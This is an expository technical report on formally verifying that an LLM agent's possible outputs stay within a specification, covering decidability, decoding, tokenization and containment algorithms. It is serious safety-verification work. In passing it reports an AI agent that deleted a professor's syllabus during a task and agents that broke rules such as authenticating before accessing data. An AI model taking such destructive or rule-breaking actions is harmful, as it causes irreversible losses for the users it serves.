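# Checking that a model's outputs stay within a formal specification: what can be decided and what cannot

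## The problem and the formal languages it uses

Verifying outputs against a formal specification means proving that everything a system can produce lies within a precisely defined set of allowed outputs. The tools come from formal language theory, the branch of computer science that studies sets of strings and the simple machines and grammars that describe them. Its central results establish quite precisely which checks a computer can and cannot carry out, and they date from the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone applied them to systems that learn from data.

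The task has become a practical problem because of agents, which are large language models connected to tools such as a file system, a booking database or a payment service. The model writes out a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it. Many calls are hard to reverse, and many of the rules about them concern order. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that requires its agent, before cancelling a reservation, to check that none of its flights has already been flown. The same cancellation call can follow or break this rule depending on whether the check came first, so a checker has to look at the sequence of calls.

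Testing estimates how often a system follows such rules. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran agents through retail and airline customer-service tasks with rules like "authenticate before accessing data". Without added safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Those were leading models in late 2025, and a newer model may well score higher. Even a perfect score would cover only the conversations tested, so it could not establish the claim at issue here, which is about all possible conversations.

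What "all" covers depends on what is being verified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines the task for a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions, as checking whether that sequence satisfies a formally stated safety property. The verifier built by He and colleagues handles plans with branches and requires every path to obey the rules before any tool runs. For instance, it rejects a plan that looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and then cancels, because no path checks whether the flight has already been flown. The model that carries out the plan can still depart from it, so He and colleagues add a monitor at run time. This report follows the most demanding version of the task, which drops the plan and covers every sequence the system itself could ever emit.

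### Strings, languages and a running example

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The running example is an agent that handles files, with an alphabet of five symbols: `open`, `close`, `read`, `ask` and `delete`. Each stands for one action, and `ask` means the agent asks the user for permission. `open read close` is a string of length three. The empty string, ε, has length zero. A language is any set of strings, finite or infinite, and Σ* is the language of all strings over the alphabet Σ.

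The choice of alphabet discards information. The symbol `delete` carries no file name, so an agent that asks about one file and deletes another produces the same string as an agent that deletes the file it asked about. He et al. avoid this by writing their rules as logical formulas that compare arguments. These formulas require the flown-status check to concern the same reservation as the cancellation, which a specification over five bare symbols cannot express.

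What it can express is a rule such as "every `delete` comes directly after an `ask`". The appeal of the rule is easy to see: Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reported just such a loss. Call this specification R, the ask rule. A finite automaton can check it. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time; each symbol moves it from its current state to the next, and it accepts the string if it ends in one of the states marked as accepting. For R, three states are enough:

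- *Plain* is the starting state. On `ask` the machine moves to *asked*, on `delete` it moves to *failed*, and on anything else it stays.
- *Asked* records that the last symbol was `ask`. Another `ask` keeps the machine there; any other symbol, `delete` included, returns it to *plain*.
- *Failed* has no way out.

The states *plain* and *asked* are accepting. The string `ask delete` passes, while `ask read delete` ends in *failed* because the permission did not come directly before the deletion. Smith (2024), in *Theory of Computing*, gives a similar three-state machine for the mirror image of this rule, that a c directly follows every b. The two rules are easy to confuse when translating a policy into symbols. Under the mirror-image rule, an agent that asks for permission would have to delete next.

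A regular language is one that some finite automaton recognises, meaning that the automaton accepts exactly the strings in the language. Regular expressions describe the same class of languages. They build languages from single symbols using choice (written |), sequence (one expression after another), and repetition any number of times (written *). R is the language of `(open | close | read | ask | ask delete)*`.

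The second specification, N, is the nesting rule: every `open` has its own later `close`, in properly nested order, and no `close` appears without a matching `open`. The other three symbols may appear anywhere. No finite automaton recognises N, because its fixed memory cannot count an unlimited number of unmatched `open` symbols. Suppose an automaton with *n* states reads each of the *n* + 1 strings made of 0 to *n* copies of `open`. Two of these strings, with different numbers of copies *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state. Appending *i* copies of `close` to each gives two strings that the automaton either accepts or rejects together, though only the first is balanced.

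Context-free grammars can handle nesting. A grammar of this kind has variables, one of which is the start variable, and rules that replace a variable by a string of symbols and variables. "Context-free" means that a rule applies wherever its variable occurs, whatever stands around it. The language of the grammar consists of all the strings of plain symbols that one can reach from the start variable. For the nesting rule the grammar is

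`N → ε | N N | open N close | read | ask | delete`

where the vertical bars separate alternative replacements. As Barak (2023), in *Restricted computational models*, points out for ordinary parentheses, matching brackets are a standard case of a language that is context-free and not regular. Every regular language, on the other hand, is also context-free.

A pushdown automaton is the machine counterpart of a context-free grammar. It is a finite automaton with a stack, a store in which it can reach only the most recently added item. To check N, the machine adds a marker to the stack at each `open`, removes one at each `close`, and ignores the rest. It rejects if it has to remove a marker from an empty stack or if markers remain at the end. Pushdown automata can be nondeterministic, which means they can have several possible moves at one point. A nondeterministic machine accepts a string if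 at least one series of moves leads to acceptance.

The agent itself needs a description too. In the example, grammar G generates exactly the strings that the agent can emit:

`S → ε | S S | open S close | read | ask delete`

Here S is the start variable, by convention, though elsewhere in this report it stands for a specification. One derivation goes from `S` to `open S close`, then to `open S S close`, and finally to `open read ask delete close`. The language of G, written L(G), is the agent's output language. A real network does not come with such a grammar, and obtaining any trustworthy description of its output language is a separate problem.

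### Five questions

Textbooks ask the same few questions about every kind of language description. All five have simple instances in the running example.

| Question | What it asks | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this string in the language? | `open read close` is in L(G). |
| Emptiness | Does the language contain no string at all? | L(G) is not empty: it contains `read`. |
| Universality | Does the language contain every string over its alphabet? | R is not universal: `delete` alone is missing. |
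| Equivalence | Do two descriptions give the same language? | L(G) and R differ: `open` alone is in R but not in L(G). |
| Containment | Is every string of one language also in the other? | L(G) ⊆ R holds, since G produces `delete` only as part of `ask delete`. |

Verification is a containment problem: deciding whether every sequence in the model's output language L is also in the specification S, written L ⊆ S. Requiring the two languages to be equal would be too strict, because a safe agent need not produce every allowed sequence. Checking one finished sequence of actions, as in the definition by Dantas and colleagues, is a membership problem, which is much easier than containment.

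Universality is the special case of containment Σ* ⊆ L, and equivalence is containment in both directions. *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 24*, a set of University of Chicago course notes, uses these relationships to carry results from one question to another. If universality is undecidable for a class of languages that contains Σ*, then containment and equivalence are also undecidable for that class.

### What "decidable" means

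In this setting, a problem is a yes-or-no question together with a class of instances, such as "given any two context-free grammars, is the language of the first contained in the language of the second?" A problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts on every instance with the right answer, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists, even with unlimited time and memory.

A problem is semi-decidable, a weaker property than decidable, if some procedure halts and answers "yes" on every instance where that is the right answer, but may run forever on the others. One example is the problem of whether a counterexample exists, meaning a string that the system can produce and the specification forbids. If L and S are given by context-free grammars, a search can go through all strings in order of length and test each for membership in both languages. Each test finishes because, as Smith shows,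 after a routine rewriting of the grammar a derivation of a non-empty string of length *n* takes exactly 2*n* − 1 steps, which leaves only finitely many derivations to try. If a counterexample exists, the search eventually reaches it. If none exists, the search never stops, and an observer can never tell from it whether the system is safe or its first violation is longer than any string tried so far.

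"L is not contained in S" is therefore semi-decidable for context-free languages. *Decidability and undecidability* (2018), course notes from Queen's University in Canada, gives the theorem that a problem is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable, because one can run the two procedures side by side until either halts. So where containment is undecidable, a procedure can in principle find every violation, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every system that has none.

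Only a class of questions can be undecidable. Whether L(G) ⊆ N holds is a single question, so either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Here a short argument shows that the answer is yes. The strings ε, `read` and `ask delete` contain no brackets, joining two balanced strings gives a balanced string, and so does wrapping one in `open` and `close`. These are all the rules of G, so every string in L(G) obeys the nesting rule. This instance was easy even though the specification is context-free and no algorithm handles all context-free specifications. Narrowing a class of questions can also change whether it is decidable. Hoogeboom's *Undecidable Problems for Context-free Grammars* considers whether a grammar generates exactly some fixed regular language, which is undecidable if that language is Σ* and decidable if it is the empty language.

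### From containment to emptiness

The standard way to attack L ⊆ S is to turn it into a question about emptiness. The complement of S, written complement(S), is the set of all strings over the alphabet that are not in S. Containment fails exactly when some string belongs to L and not to S, which means that it belongs to both L and complement(S). Hence

L ⊆ S if and only if L ∩ complement(S) = ∅.

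The intersection on the right is the set of all counterexamples. Using the equation requires a machine or grammar for that set and a way to tell whether it is empty.

Whether one can build such a description depends on closure. A class of languages is closed under an operation if applying it to members of the class always gives another member. Regular languages are closed under complement, because swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of an automaton with exactly one move for each state and symbol gives an automaton for the complement. For the ask rule, the new automaton accepts precisely the strings that end in *failed*. Regular languages are also closed under intersection, because a larger automaton can run two others in step by tracking the pair of states they are in, and there are only finitely many pairs.

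Context-free languages are not closed under intersection or complement. *A short survey around the pumping lemma for context-free languages* (2024) shows this for intersection with two context-free languages. Strings in the first have some *a*s, then equally many *b*s, then any positive number of *c*s. Strings in the second have any positive number of *a*s, then some *b*s, then equally many *c*s. The intersection contains the strings with equal numbers of all three letters, in that order, and no context-free grammar generates it. Roughly, a stack that has matched the *a*s against the *b*s is empty by the time the *c*s begin, so it cannot check their number. The result for complement follows because context-free languages are closed under union and A ∩ B is the complement of complement(A) ∪ complement(B), so closure under complement would imply closure under intersection.

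The intersection of a context-free language and a regular language is always context-free. One pushdown automaton can simulate the machines for both languages on the same string, because the finite automaton for the regular language needs no stack. It is also decidable whether the intersection is empty. Given a grammar for the intersection, an algorithm marks every terminal symbol, then repeatedly marks any variable that has a rule whose right-hand side is empty or contains only marked symbols, until it can mark no more. The language is empty exactly when the start variable remains unmarked. The algorithm must stop because a grammar has finitely many variables.

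Whether the containment L ⊆ S is decidable depends on which side is regular. It is decidable when L is context-free and S is regular, and undecidable in general when L is regular and S is context-free. People often misquote this as "containment is decidable when one side is regular". Hoogeboom states both results and credits the undecidability results to a 1961 paper by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Micha Perles and Eli Shamir. *TOC Tutorial 9* (2013), a problem sheet from the Chennai Mathematical Institute, has students determine which of the two problems is decidable.

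The closure facts explain why the problem is decidable when the specification S is regular. In that case complement(S) is also regular, its intersection with a context-free L is context-free, and the marking procedure can test whether that intersection is empty. The check of L(G) against the ask rule works this way. When S is context-free, the method can fail at the first step, because complement(S) may not be context-free. This doesn't prove the problem undecidable, since another method might work; the Queen's notes make the same point about the similar case of equivalence. Ruling out every method takes a separate proof, which encodes the computations of an arbitrary computer program as strings.

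## Stating what the model's output language is

L ⊆ S is true or false only once L is defined, and a trained network alone does not define it. With the same weights, the output language L can contain every string, a single string or almost nothing, depending on how the surrounding software picks the next piece of text. The check is bound to fail if L contains every string and bound to pass if L is empty, so neither result is much evidence about the network.

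### From probabilities to a set of strings

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. After any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and to an end symbol that stops generation. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a finished string as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability of the end symbol given the whole string.

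To get from these probabilities to a language, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, define the language of a model as the set of finite strings that generation can return. They show that a string belongs to it exactly when its probability is positive. For a claim about every possible output this is the natural definition, but it has an awkward consequence. The last operation in a typical language model is a softmax, which turns a score *z* for each token *v* into a probability:

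p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w), where w runs over the whole vocabulary.

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. It follows, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, remark, that every finite sequence is possible after every prompt. (On real hardware, rounding can turn a minute probability into zero, but that is a poor foundation for a guarantee.)

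If the software samples directly from these probabilities, then L = Σ*, and the verification problem is whether Σ* ⊆ S, which is the universality question for the specification. The answer is no if S forbids even one string. On this reading, a carefully trained agent and a network with random weights both fail the ask rule.

### How decoding changes the language

Most systems instead discard some tokens before choosing one. The procedure that chooses each token from the probabilities is called decoding. Suppose the file agent has just emitted `read`, and its next-step probabilities are 0.45 for `ask`, 0.30 for the end symbol, 0.15 for `close`, 0.06 for `read`, 0.03 for `open` and 0.01 for `delete`.

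| Decoding method | Rule at each step | What can follow `read` here |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Draw from all the probabilities | Anything, including `delete` |
| Top-k, with k = 3 | Keep the k most probable options and draw from them | `ask`, end, `close` |
| Top-p, with p = 0.95 | Keep the smallest set of most probable options whose total reaches p | `ask`, end, `close`, `read` |
| Greedy | Take the most probable option | `ask` |

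Only plain sampling can produce `read delete`, which breaks the ask rule. Excluding that one string isn't enough to prove containment under truncation, because truncation must remove `delete` after every string the agent can reach that does not end in `ask`, and there may be infinitely many of those. Whether containment holds under truncation therefore depends on the network and is hard to determine.

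Temperature, another common setting, divides the scores by a constant before the softmax. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this alone removes no token, though software defaults may add truncation that the user did not ask for. Temperature zero is the exception, since by convention it means greedy decoding. The paper also reports that top-p sampling, which does truncate, still kept an average of 86 tokens per step at p = 0.9 and 211 at p = 0.95 across five open models.

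Iturbide and colleagues treat prompts, top-k, top-p, temperature and format filters as transformations that each turn one language model into another. The output language is the language of the model at the end of the chain. Their example uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a prompt asking for a real number between 0 and 1. A filter allows only strings of the form `0.[0-9]*`, and top-k sampling keeps 200 tokens. At temperature 1, any digit can follow `0.`. After a digit from 1 to 5, the model can only stop. After any other digit, no permitted token remains and generation fails. The probability of failure is about 0.434. Under greedy decoding with the same prompt and filter, the output language is {0.5}.

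Once a model's output language has shrunk to one string, checking containment only means checking whether that string belongs to the specification. It is easy to check that 0.5 is less than 0.9, but doing so reveals very little about GPT-2. Ordinary sampling settings can also shrink a language to nearly one string. Iturbide and colleagues asked four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family for a number in scientific notation, using the recommended settings (k = 20, p = 0.8, temperature 0.7). In 3,000 generations, Qwen3-4B-2507 produced only one sequence, 1.23e-1.

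Even with greedy decoding, a deployed system may produce more than one string for the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt greedily, alone and in batches of different sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged from the solo run at token 58; the other batches matched the solo run. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of addition, which low-level software routines can change with the batch. The tiny difference that results can reverse the ranking of the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. A claim about greedy outputs therefore has to fix the batch conditions or cover every string that any of them can produce.

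A length limit changes the language in another way. If generation reaches *n* tokens without an end symbol, the software typically returns the tokens generated so far. This makes the output language finite, which helps with checking, but the language then contains unfinished strings. An agent that always closes its files when allowed to finish can be cut off after `open read`, which violates the nesting rule.

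### Setting a probability threshold

Tiny probabilities cause the problem, so an obvious remedy is to ignore them by setting a threshold. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) applies the threshold to each token. Its "locally ε-truncated support" is the set of strings in which every token, including the end symbol, has a probability of at least ε given the tokens before it. This set can be infinite, and it can coincide with an interesting formal language. A threshold on whole strings does not work well because the probabilities of different strings add up to at most 1. No more than 1,000 strings can each have a probability of at least 0.001, for example, and long strings fall below any fixed threshold whether or not they are acceptable.

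The language defined by the threshold depends on ε, so one model has many such languages, and for a softmax model a small enough ε gives Σ* again. The larger problem is that this language describes the actual outputs only if the decoder enforces the threshold. Suppose ε = 0.001 and an agent has a probability of 0.0009 of emitting a forbidden token at each of 1,000 steps. No string containing that token meets the threshold, so the language is contained in the specification. But if the software samples without truncation, about 59% of runs contain a violation.

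The alternative is to keep the full distribution and ask how much of it satisfies the specification. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this quantity for a given prompt. The program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that pass, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that fail. The user picks a risk threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments. A prompt counts as safe once the lower bound reaches the threshold and as risky once the upper bound drops below it. For 300 code-completion prompts, with responses of at most 32 tokens, the program found Qwen3-4B risky on 103 and safe on 54, and left 143 undecided.

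"Safe" in this sense allows up to one response in ten to break the rule. This criterion may be more useful than containment for a system that samples freely, because containment requires a violation probability of exactly zero. But the two criteria are different, and no theorem about L ⊆ S carries over to this one.

### One prompt or every prompt

Each prompt *v* has its own output language, L_v. The model stays within the specification S on that prompt if L_v ⊆ S, and the system stays within S if the union of L_v over all prompts is a subset of S. For an agent, "prompt" must include everything the model reads, such as user messages, file contents and the results of earlier tool calls, some of which an attacker may have written.

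Whether the output language is defined for one prompt or for all prompts matters most under greedy decoding. For one prompt, the language contains one string or very few. Over all prompts, it may be enormous, because a user can ask the model to repeat a given text, and a model that reliably complies has an output language close to Σ*. So a claim that outputs stay within a specification for every prompt will usually fail unless something outside the network restricts them.

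A statistical claim about a distribution of prompts falls between the two. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts drawn at random from a collection of ordinary requests wrapped in adversarial instructions. In their privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked set. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models. The bounds for each prompt are certain, but the step from the sample to the distribution is an estimate, and it applies only to that distribution.

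### Unfinished and endless outputs

The definition of output language so far covers only finished strings, so it leaves out runs that never stop. In an example from Cotterell and colleagues, a coin is equally likely to land on heads (H) or tails (T) on the first toss. After heads, it lands on heads forever. After tails, each step is equally likely to give another tails or the end symbol. The finished strings are T, TT, TTT and so on, so the coin satisfies the specification "no H" under this definition, even though half of all runs produce H forever.

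The decoding method can also keep a language model from stopping. Welleck and colleagues construct a model that is certain to stop under plain sampling but always ranks the end symbol last. It never stops under a method that discards at least the lowest-ranked option, such as greedy, top-k or top-p decoding. They also found very long runs in trained networks, and proposed always keeping the end symbol among the options. Iturbide and colleagues got fewer than 100 distinct finished outputs from Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 at its recommended settings, because truncation usually removed the end symbol. A check on finished strings alone would have had very few to examine.

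The gap is more serious for an agent, because its tool calls may run as soon as it emits them. If it emits `delete` without permission and then generates forever, the file is gone even though the output never finishes. The remedy is to check every finite prefix that generation can reach, including prefixes of outputs that never finish.

Prefix checking suits safety properties, which are rules that a system can only break at some definite point, after which no continuation repairs the damage. The ask rule is one: its automaton cannot leave the state *failed*, and every prefix of an allowed string is itself allowed. The nesting rule is not, since `open` violates it while `open close` does not. For such rules one can replace S by its prefix closure, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines as

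Pref(S) = {u : some v exists with uv in S}.

For the nesting rule, Pref(N) is the set of strings in which every `close` has its own earlier `open`. Membership in Pref(N) does not require the agent to eventually close its files. Anyone who needs that guarantee can also check finished strings against N, but must then decide what a length limit may cut off.

### Tokens or characters

The network emits tokens, but people usually write specifications about text, and the same text can come from many token strings. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the GPT-2 tokenizer encodes `aaaa` as one token, although `aaa` followed by `a`, or `aa` twice, decodes to the same text. The encoding that the tokenizer chooses is called canonical. Training data contain only canonical encodings, but *Language Models over Canonical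 Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a softmax gives every other encoding a positive probability too, and counts hundreds of them for the short text "Hello, world". A check that covers only canonical encodings can therefore miss forbidden text that the model produces through a noncanonical one.

Fortunately, the translation from tokens to text has a simple structure. Write h(x) for the text of a token string x. Decoding replaces each token by its characters and joins the results, so

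h(xy) = h(x)h(y) for all token strings x and y.

A map with this property is a homomorphism. The reverse translation is not a homomorphism. Geng and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that has separate tokens for `[` and `]` but encodes `[]` as a single third token.

Let h⁻¹(S) be the set of all token strings whose text is in S. If L is the model's output language over tokens, then

h(L) ⊆ S if and only if L ⊆ h⁻¹(S),

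because both sides mean that every token string in L has a text in S. Checking the text is thus the same as checking the tokens against h⁻¹(S), which automatically includes all encodings.

If S is regular, so is h⁻¹(S). A finite automaton for h⁻¹(S) can use the same states as one for S. When it reads a token, it moves to the state that the original automaton would reach after reading the token's characters one by one. For the format `0.[0-9]*`, an automaton that has read `0` and then receives the token `.5` moves past the decimal point to the state that accepts further digits. If S is context-free, Geng and colleagues add a buffer to a pushdown automaton for S. The buffer holds the characters of the current token and feeds them to the original automaton. Because the vocabulary is finite, the buffer has finitely many possible contents, so the new machine is still a pushdown automaton and h⁻¹(S)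 is context-free.

Decoding with real tokenizers can fail to be a homomorphism in two ways, both fixable. A tokenizer may split a Chinese character across two tokens, neither of which is a character by itself. Describing text as bytes instead of characters restores the homomorphism. Some tokenizers, including LLaMA's, attach a space to the start of a word and delete it at the start of the text, so the first token decodes differently from the rest. Adding a leading space to every string in the specification fixes this without changing the specification's language class.

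If a system does block non-canonical encodings, one can restrict the check to canonical ones. Geng and colleagues left open whether these form a regular language. Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024) report in *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* that they do for byte-pair encoding, the most common tokenization method, and build automata for them. Intersecting a regular or context-free language with a regular one gives a language of the same class, so the restriction does not make a decidable check undecidable.

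### What can stand on the model side

These choices determine which set L is, but an algorithm needs a finite description of it. Four kinds are available:

- A grammar that filters generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes the method: at each step, the software allows only tokens after which the text is still the beginning of some string in the grammar's language.
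- A learned surrogate, meaning an automaton or grammar inferred from the network's behaviour. A proof about it carries over to the network only as far as the two agree.
- The network's own weights, together with the decoding rule. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, treats networks as mathematical objects of this kind, from simple feed-forward ones to transformers, the design behind current language models.
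- A finite set of outputs of bounded length. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) keeps at most *k* tokens per step, and fewer if their total probability reaches a set level. Every finite language is regular, and one can test its members one at a time even against a context-free specification, if there are not too many.

The problem is simplest when a filter restricts the model's output to a grammar G. Every finished output then lies in L(G), so if L(G) ⊆ S, every finished output lies in S, whatever the network's weights, training or prompt. In the running example, the file agent's grammar G satisfies the ask rule, so any network behind that filter satisfies it too, even if an attacker has manipulated the network through its prompt. The guarantee depends on the filter working correctly, and generation can still stop at a dead end, where the filter leaves no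 token to choose.

For the ask rule, the same check also covers unfinished and endless outputs, because a working filter lets through only prefixes of strings in L(G), and every prefix of a string that obeys the ask rule also obeys it. The check does not extend to these outputs for the nesting rule, because a length limit can cut off a balanced string partway through and leave it unbalanced.

In general, L(G) ⊆ S is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. Suppose a developer adds the rule `S → delete` to G, where `S` is the grammar's start variable. The containment in the ask rule now fails, with `delete` as a counterexample, but a network with greedy decoding may never emit it. Under plain sampling, the softmax gives a positive probability to every token that the filter allows, so every string in L(G) is a possible output and the condition is also necessary.

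Because G is an ordinary context-free grammar, the classical theorems on containment apply to L(G) ⊆ S exactly, with no approximation of the network.

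## Running the check against a regular specification

When the output language is context-free and the specification is regular, an algorithm can always decide containment by reducing it to an emptiness test. *Some Problems in Formal Language Theory Known as Decidable are Proved EXPTIME* (Kasai and Iwata, 1992) gives the whole procedure in five lines. With a small addition, the procedure also produces a counterexample whenever containment fails.

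### The product grammar

The first step is to take the complement, which only swaps the automaton's accepting and non-accepting states. The ask rule's automaton has states 0 (*plain*), 1 (*asked*) and 2 (*failed*), and after the swap only state 2 accepts. People often leave out the failed state and treat a missing move as a rejection. Swapping the states of that smaller automaton leaves no accepting state, so the intersection is empty and every grammar passes. To avoid this, the failed state has to be added back before the swap.

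The next step combines the grammar with the complement automaton. Each variable of the new grammar is a triple (p, A, q), where A is a variable of the old grammar and p and q are states. It generates exactly those strings of A that take the automaton from p to q. For a grammar with at most two variables or a single symbol on the right of each rule, the product has these rules:

- For each rule A → B C and all states p, r and q, add (p, A, q) → (p, B, r) (r, C, q). The state r is where the automaton stands when B's string ends and C's begins.
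- For each rule A → a and each move from p to q on the symbol a, add (p, A, q) → a.
- For each rule A → ε and each state p, add (p, A, p) → ε, since the empty string moves the automaton nowhere.
- For each accepting state f of the complement automaton, add a rule from a new start variable to (p₀, `S`, f), where p₀ is the automaton's starting state and `S` is the old start variable.

Each derivation in this grammar combines a derivation in the old grammar with a run of the automaton on the same string. The product grammar therefore generates exactly the counterexamples.

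With |V| variables, |P| rules and |Q| states, there are on the order of |V||Q|² triples. There are on the order of |P||Q|³ product rules if no rule has more than two symbols on its right-hand side. *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) gives the general bound as |P||Q|^m, where m is one more than the length of the longest right-hand side. Splitting longer rules into chains of two-symbol rules first keeps the exponent at three.

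The file agent's grammar G needs a little of this splitting, because `open S close` has three parts:

`S → ε | S S | O T | read | A D` and `T → S C`

Here `O`, `C`, `A` and `D` are variables that produce `open`, `close`, `ask` and `delete`. Each triple combines a variable with two states, so six variables and three states make 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 triples. The product has 127 rules: 4 × 27 = 108 from the four rules with two variables on the right, 3 from the rule for ε, 15 from the five rules for single symbols, and 1 for the start variable.

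### Marking, and reading off a counterexample

The emptiness test marks every triple that generates some string. It first marks the 16 triples that have a rule with no variables on the right. The next round adds (0, `T`, 0), (1, `T`, 0) and (2, `T`, 2), and the round after that adds nothing, so the test stops with 19 of the 54 triples marked. A counterexample would require the triple (0, `S`, 2), which is unmarked, so every string in L(G) satisfies the ask rule.

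Now suppose a developer adds the rule `S → ask S delete`, so that the agent can do other work between getting permission and deleting. In the specification, `ask` leads from state 0 to state 1. The inner `S` can generate `read`, which leads from 1 back to 0, so (1, `S`, 0) is marked. Then `delete` leads from 0 to 2, so the program also marks (0, `S`, 2), and containment fails. To recover a counterexample, the program stores the rule that caused each mark, then expands those rules starting from (0, `S`, 2), which gives `ask read delete`.

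Storing rules is safer than storing strings, because even the shortest string a small grammar generates can be very long. If one variable produces `read` and each of 30 more variables produces two copies of the one before it, the last variable generates a single string of more than a billion symbols.

Most of the 127 product rules in the example never take part in a derivation. *The intersection of Finite State Automata and Definite Clause Grammars* calls the plain construction impractical for this reason. In the paper's own example, intersecting a small grammar with the four-symbol sentence `a a b b` would have produced 88 rules. A slightly generalised ordinary parser builds a much smaller intersection grammar.

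Another method skips the product grammar and records the marks on the automaton itself. *A Uniform Framework for Problems on Context-Free Grammars* (Esparza, Rossmanith and Schwoon, 2024; first appeared in 2000) gives an algorithm of this kind. *A Uniform Framework for Language Inclusion Problems* (Doveri, Ganty and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) reduces it to one instruction: if the grammar has a rule X → β and the automaton can get from p to q along β, add an edge labelled X from p to q. Once no new edge can be added, a counterexample exists exactly if an edge labelled `S` leads from the starting state to an accepting state of the complement. For G, the `S` edges run from 0 to 0, 1 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The developer's extra rule adds one from 0 to 2.

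Such intersections are practical with realistic grammars. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (Considine, 2025) intersects a Python grammar with an automaton that accepts all strings within a few edits of a broken program, to find every valid repair in that range. The method fills a table with one entry per triple and never writes out the product rules. The complete tool answered in under a second for errors of up to three edits in programs of up to 80 tokens. Its automata have no loops, so the number of rounds is at most the length of their longest path. Specification automata usually have loops, and then the limit is the number of triples. Filters that enforce a specification during generation can use the same product construction at each step.

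### The same check with state maps

Minamide (2007), in *Verified Decision Procedures on Context-Free Grammars*, decides containment without a complement or a product grammar. The idea is that a string matters to the specification only through its effect on the automaton's states. In a deterministic automaton, that effect is a map saying where the automaton ends up from each possible state. Write (a, b, c) for the map that sends state 0 to a, state 1 to b and state 2 to c. The symbols of the running example then have these maps:

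| String | Map | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ε | (0, 1, 2) | The identity: nothing changes |
| `read`, `open` or `close` | (0, 0, 2) | Any earlier permission lapses |
| `ask` | (1, 1, 2) | Permission is fresh |
| `delete` | (2, 0, 2) | A violation, unless permission was fresh |

Joining two strings composes their maps. For `ask delete`, state 0 goes to 1 and then to 0, state 1 stays at 1 and then goes to 0, and state 2 stays at 2, so the map is (0, 0, 2).

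The procedure computes, for each variable, the set of maps of all the strings it generates. It starts from empty sets and applies the grammar's rules until nothing changes. For the original grammar G, the calculation is short:

1. The rule for ε contributes the identity. The rules for `read` and `ask delete` both contribute (0, 0, 2).
2. The rule `S S` composes any two maps already in the set, which gives the identity or (0, 0, 2) again.
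3. The rule `open S close` gives (0, 0, 2), whichever of the two maps stands in the middle.

The set for `S` is therefore {identity, (0, 0, 2)}. Both maps send the starting state 0 to 0, which is an accepting state of the ask rule. So every string in L(G) leaves the automaton in state 0, and containment holds. The calculation had to stop because there are only 3³ = 27 maps on three states and the set never shrinks.

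With the extra rule `S → ask S delete`, putting the identity in the middle gives (0, 0, 2) again. Putting (0, 0, 2) in the middle gives a new map, (2, 2, 2), because states 0 and 1 both go to 1, then to 0, then to 2, while state 2 stays where it is. This map sends the starting state to *failed*. Since (0, 0, 2) came from `read`, the counterexample is again `ask read delete`.

For a nondeterministic automaton, Minamide replaces each string's map with a relation, the set of pairs (p, q) such that the string can take the automaton from state p to state q. The specification allows a string if its relation contains a pair from the starting state to an accepting state. Containment holds if every relation in the set for `S` contains such a pair.

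Minamide proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, that this procedure answers "yes" exactly when containment holds. The work grew out of an analyser that uses a context-free grammar to approximate the text a PHP web program can output. The verification task is the same, with an ordinary program in place of a network.

The proof covers the procedure as a mathematical definition and does not by itself provide a fast program. Minamide generated runnable code only for a related procedure that tests whether all strings of a grammar are balanced. On two grammars with 170 and 70 rules, that code took 32.6 and 16.7 seconds, while the handwritten version took 0.016 and 0.003 seconds. Another entry in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, *Pre*, supplies executable, verified versions of the edge-adding approach. Given an automaton for the complement of a specification, these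 versions can also check containment.

### What the check costs

With a deterministic specification automaton, the check takes polynomial time. Combining 1,000 two-variable grammar rules with a 50-state automaton gives at most 125 million product rules, which an ordinary computer can handle. Marking from the bottom up usually processes far fewer. Using state maps can take longer. An automaton with ten states has 100 pairs of states but ten billion maps, and some grammars can reach all of them.

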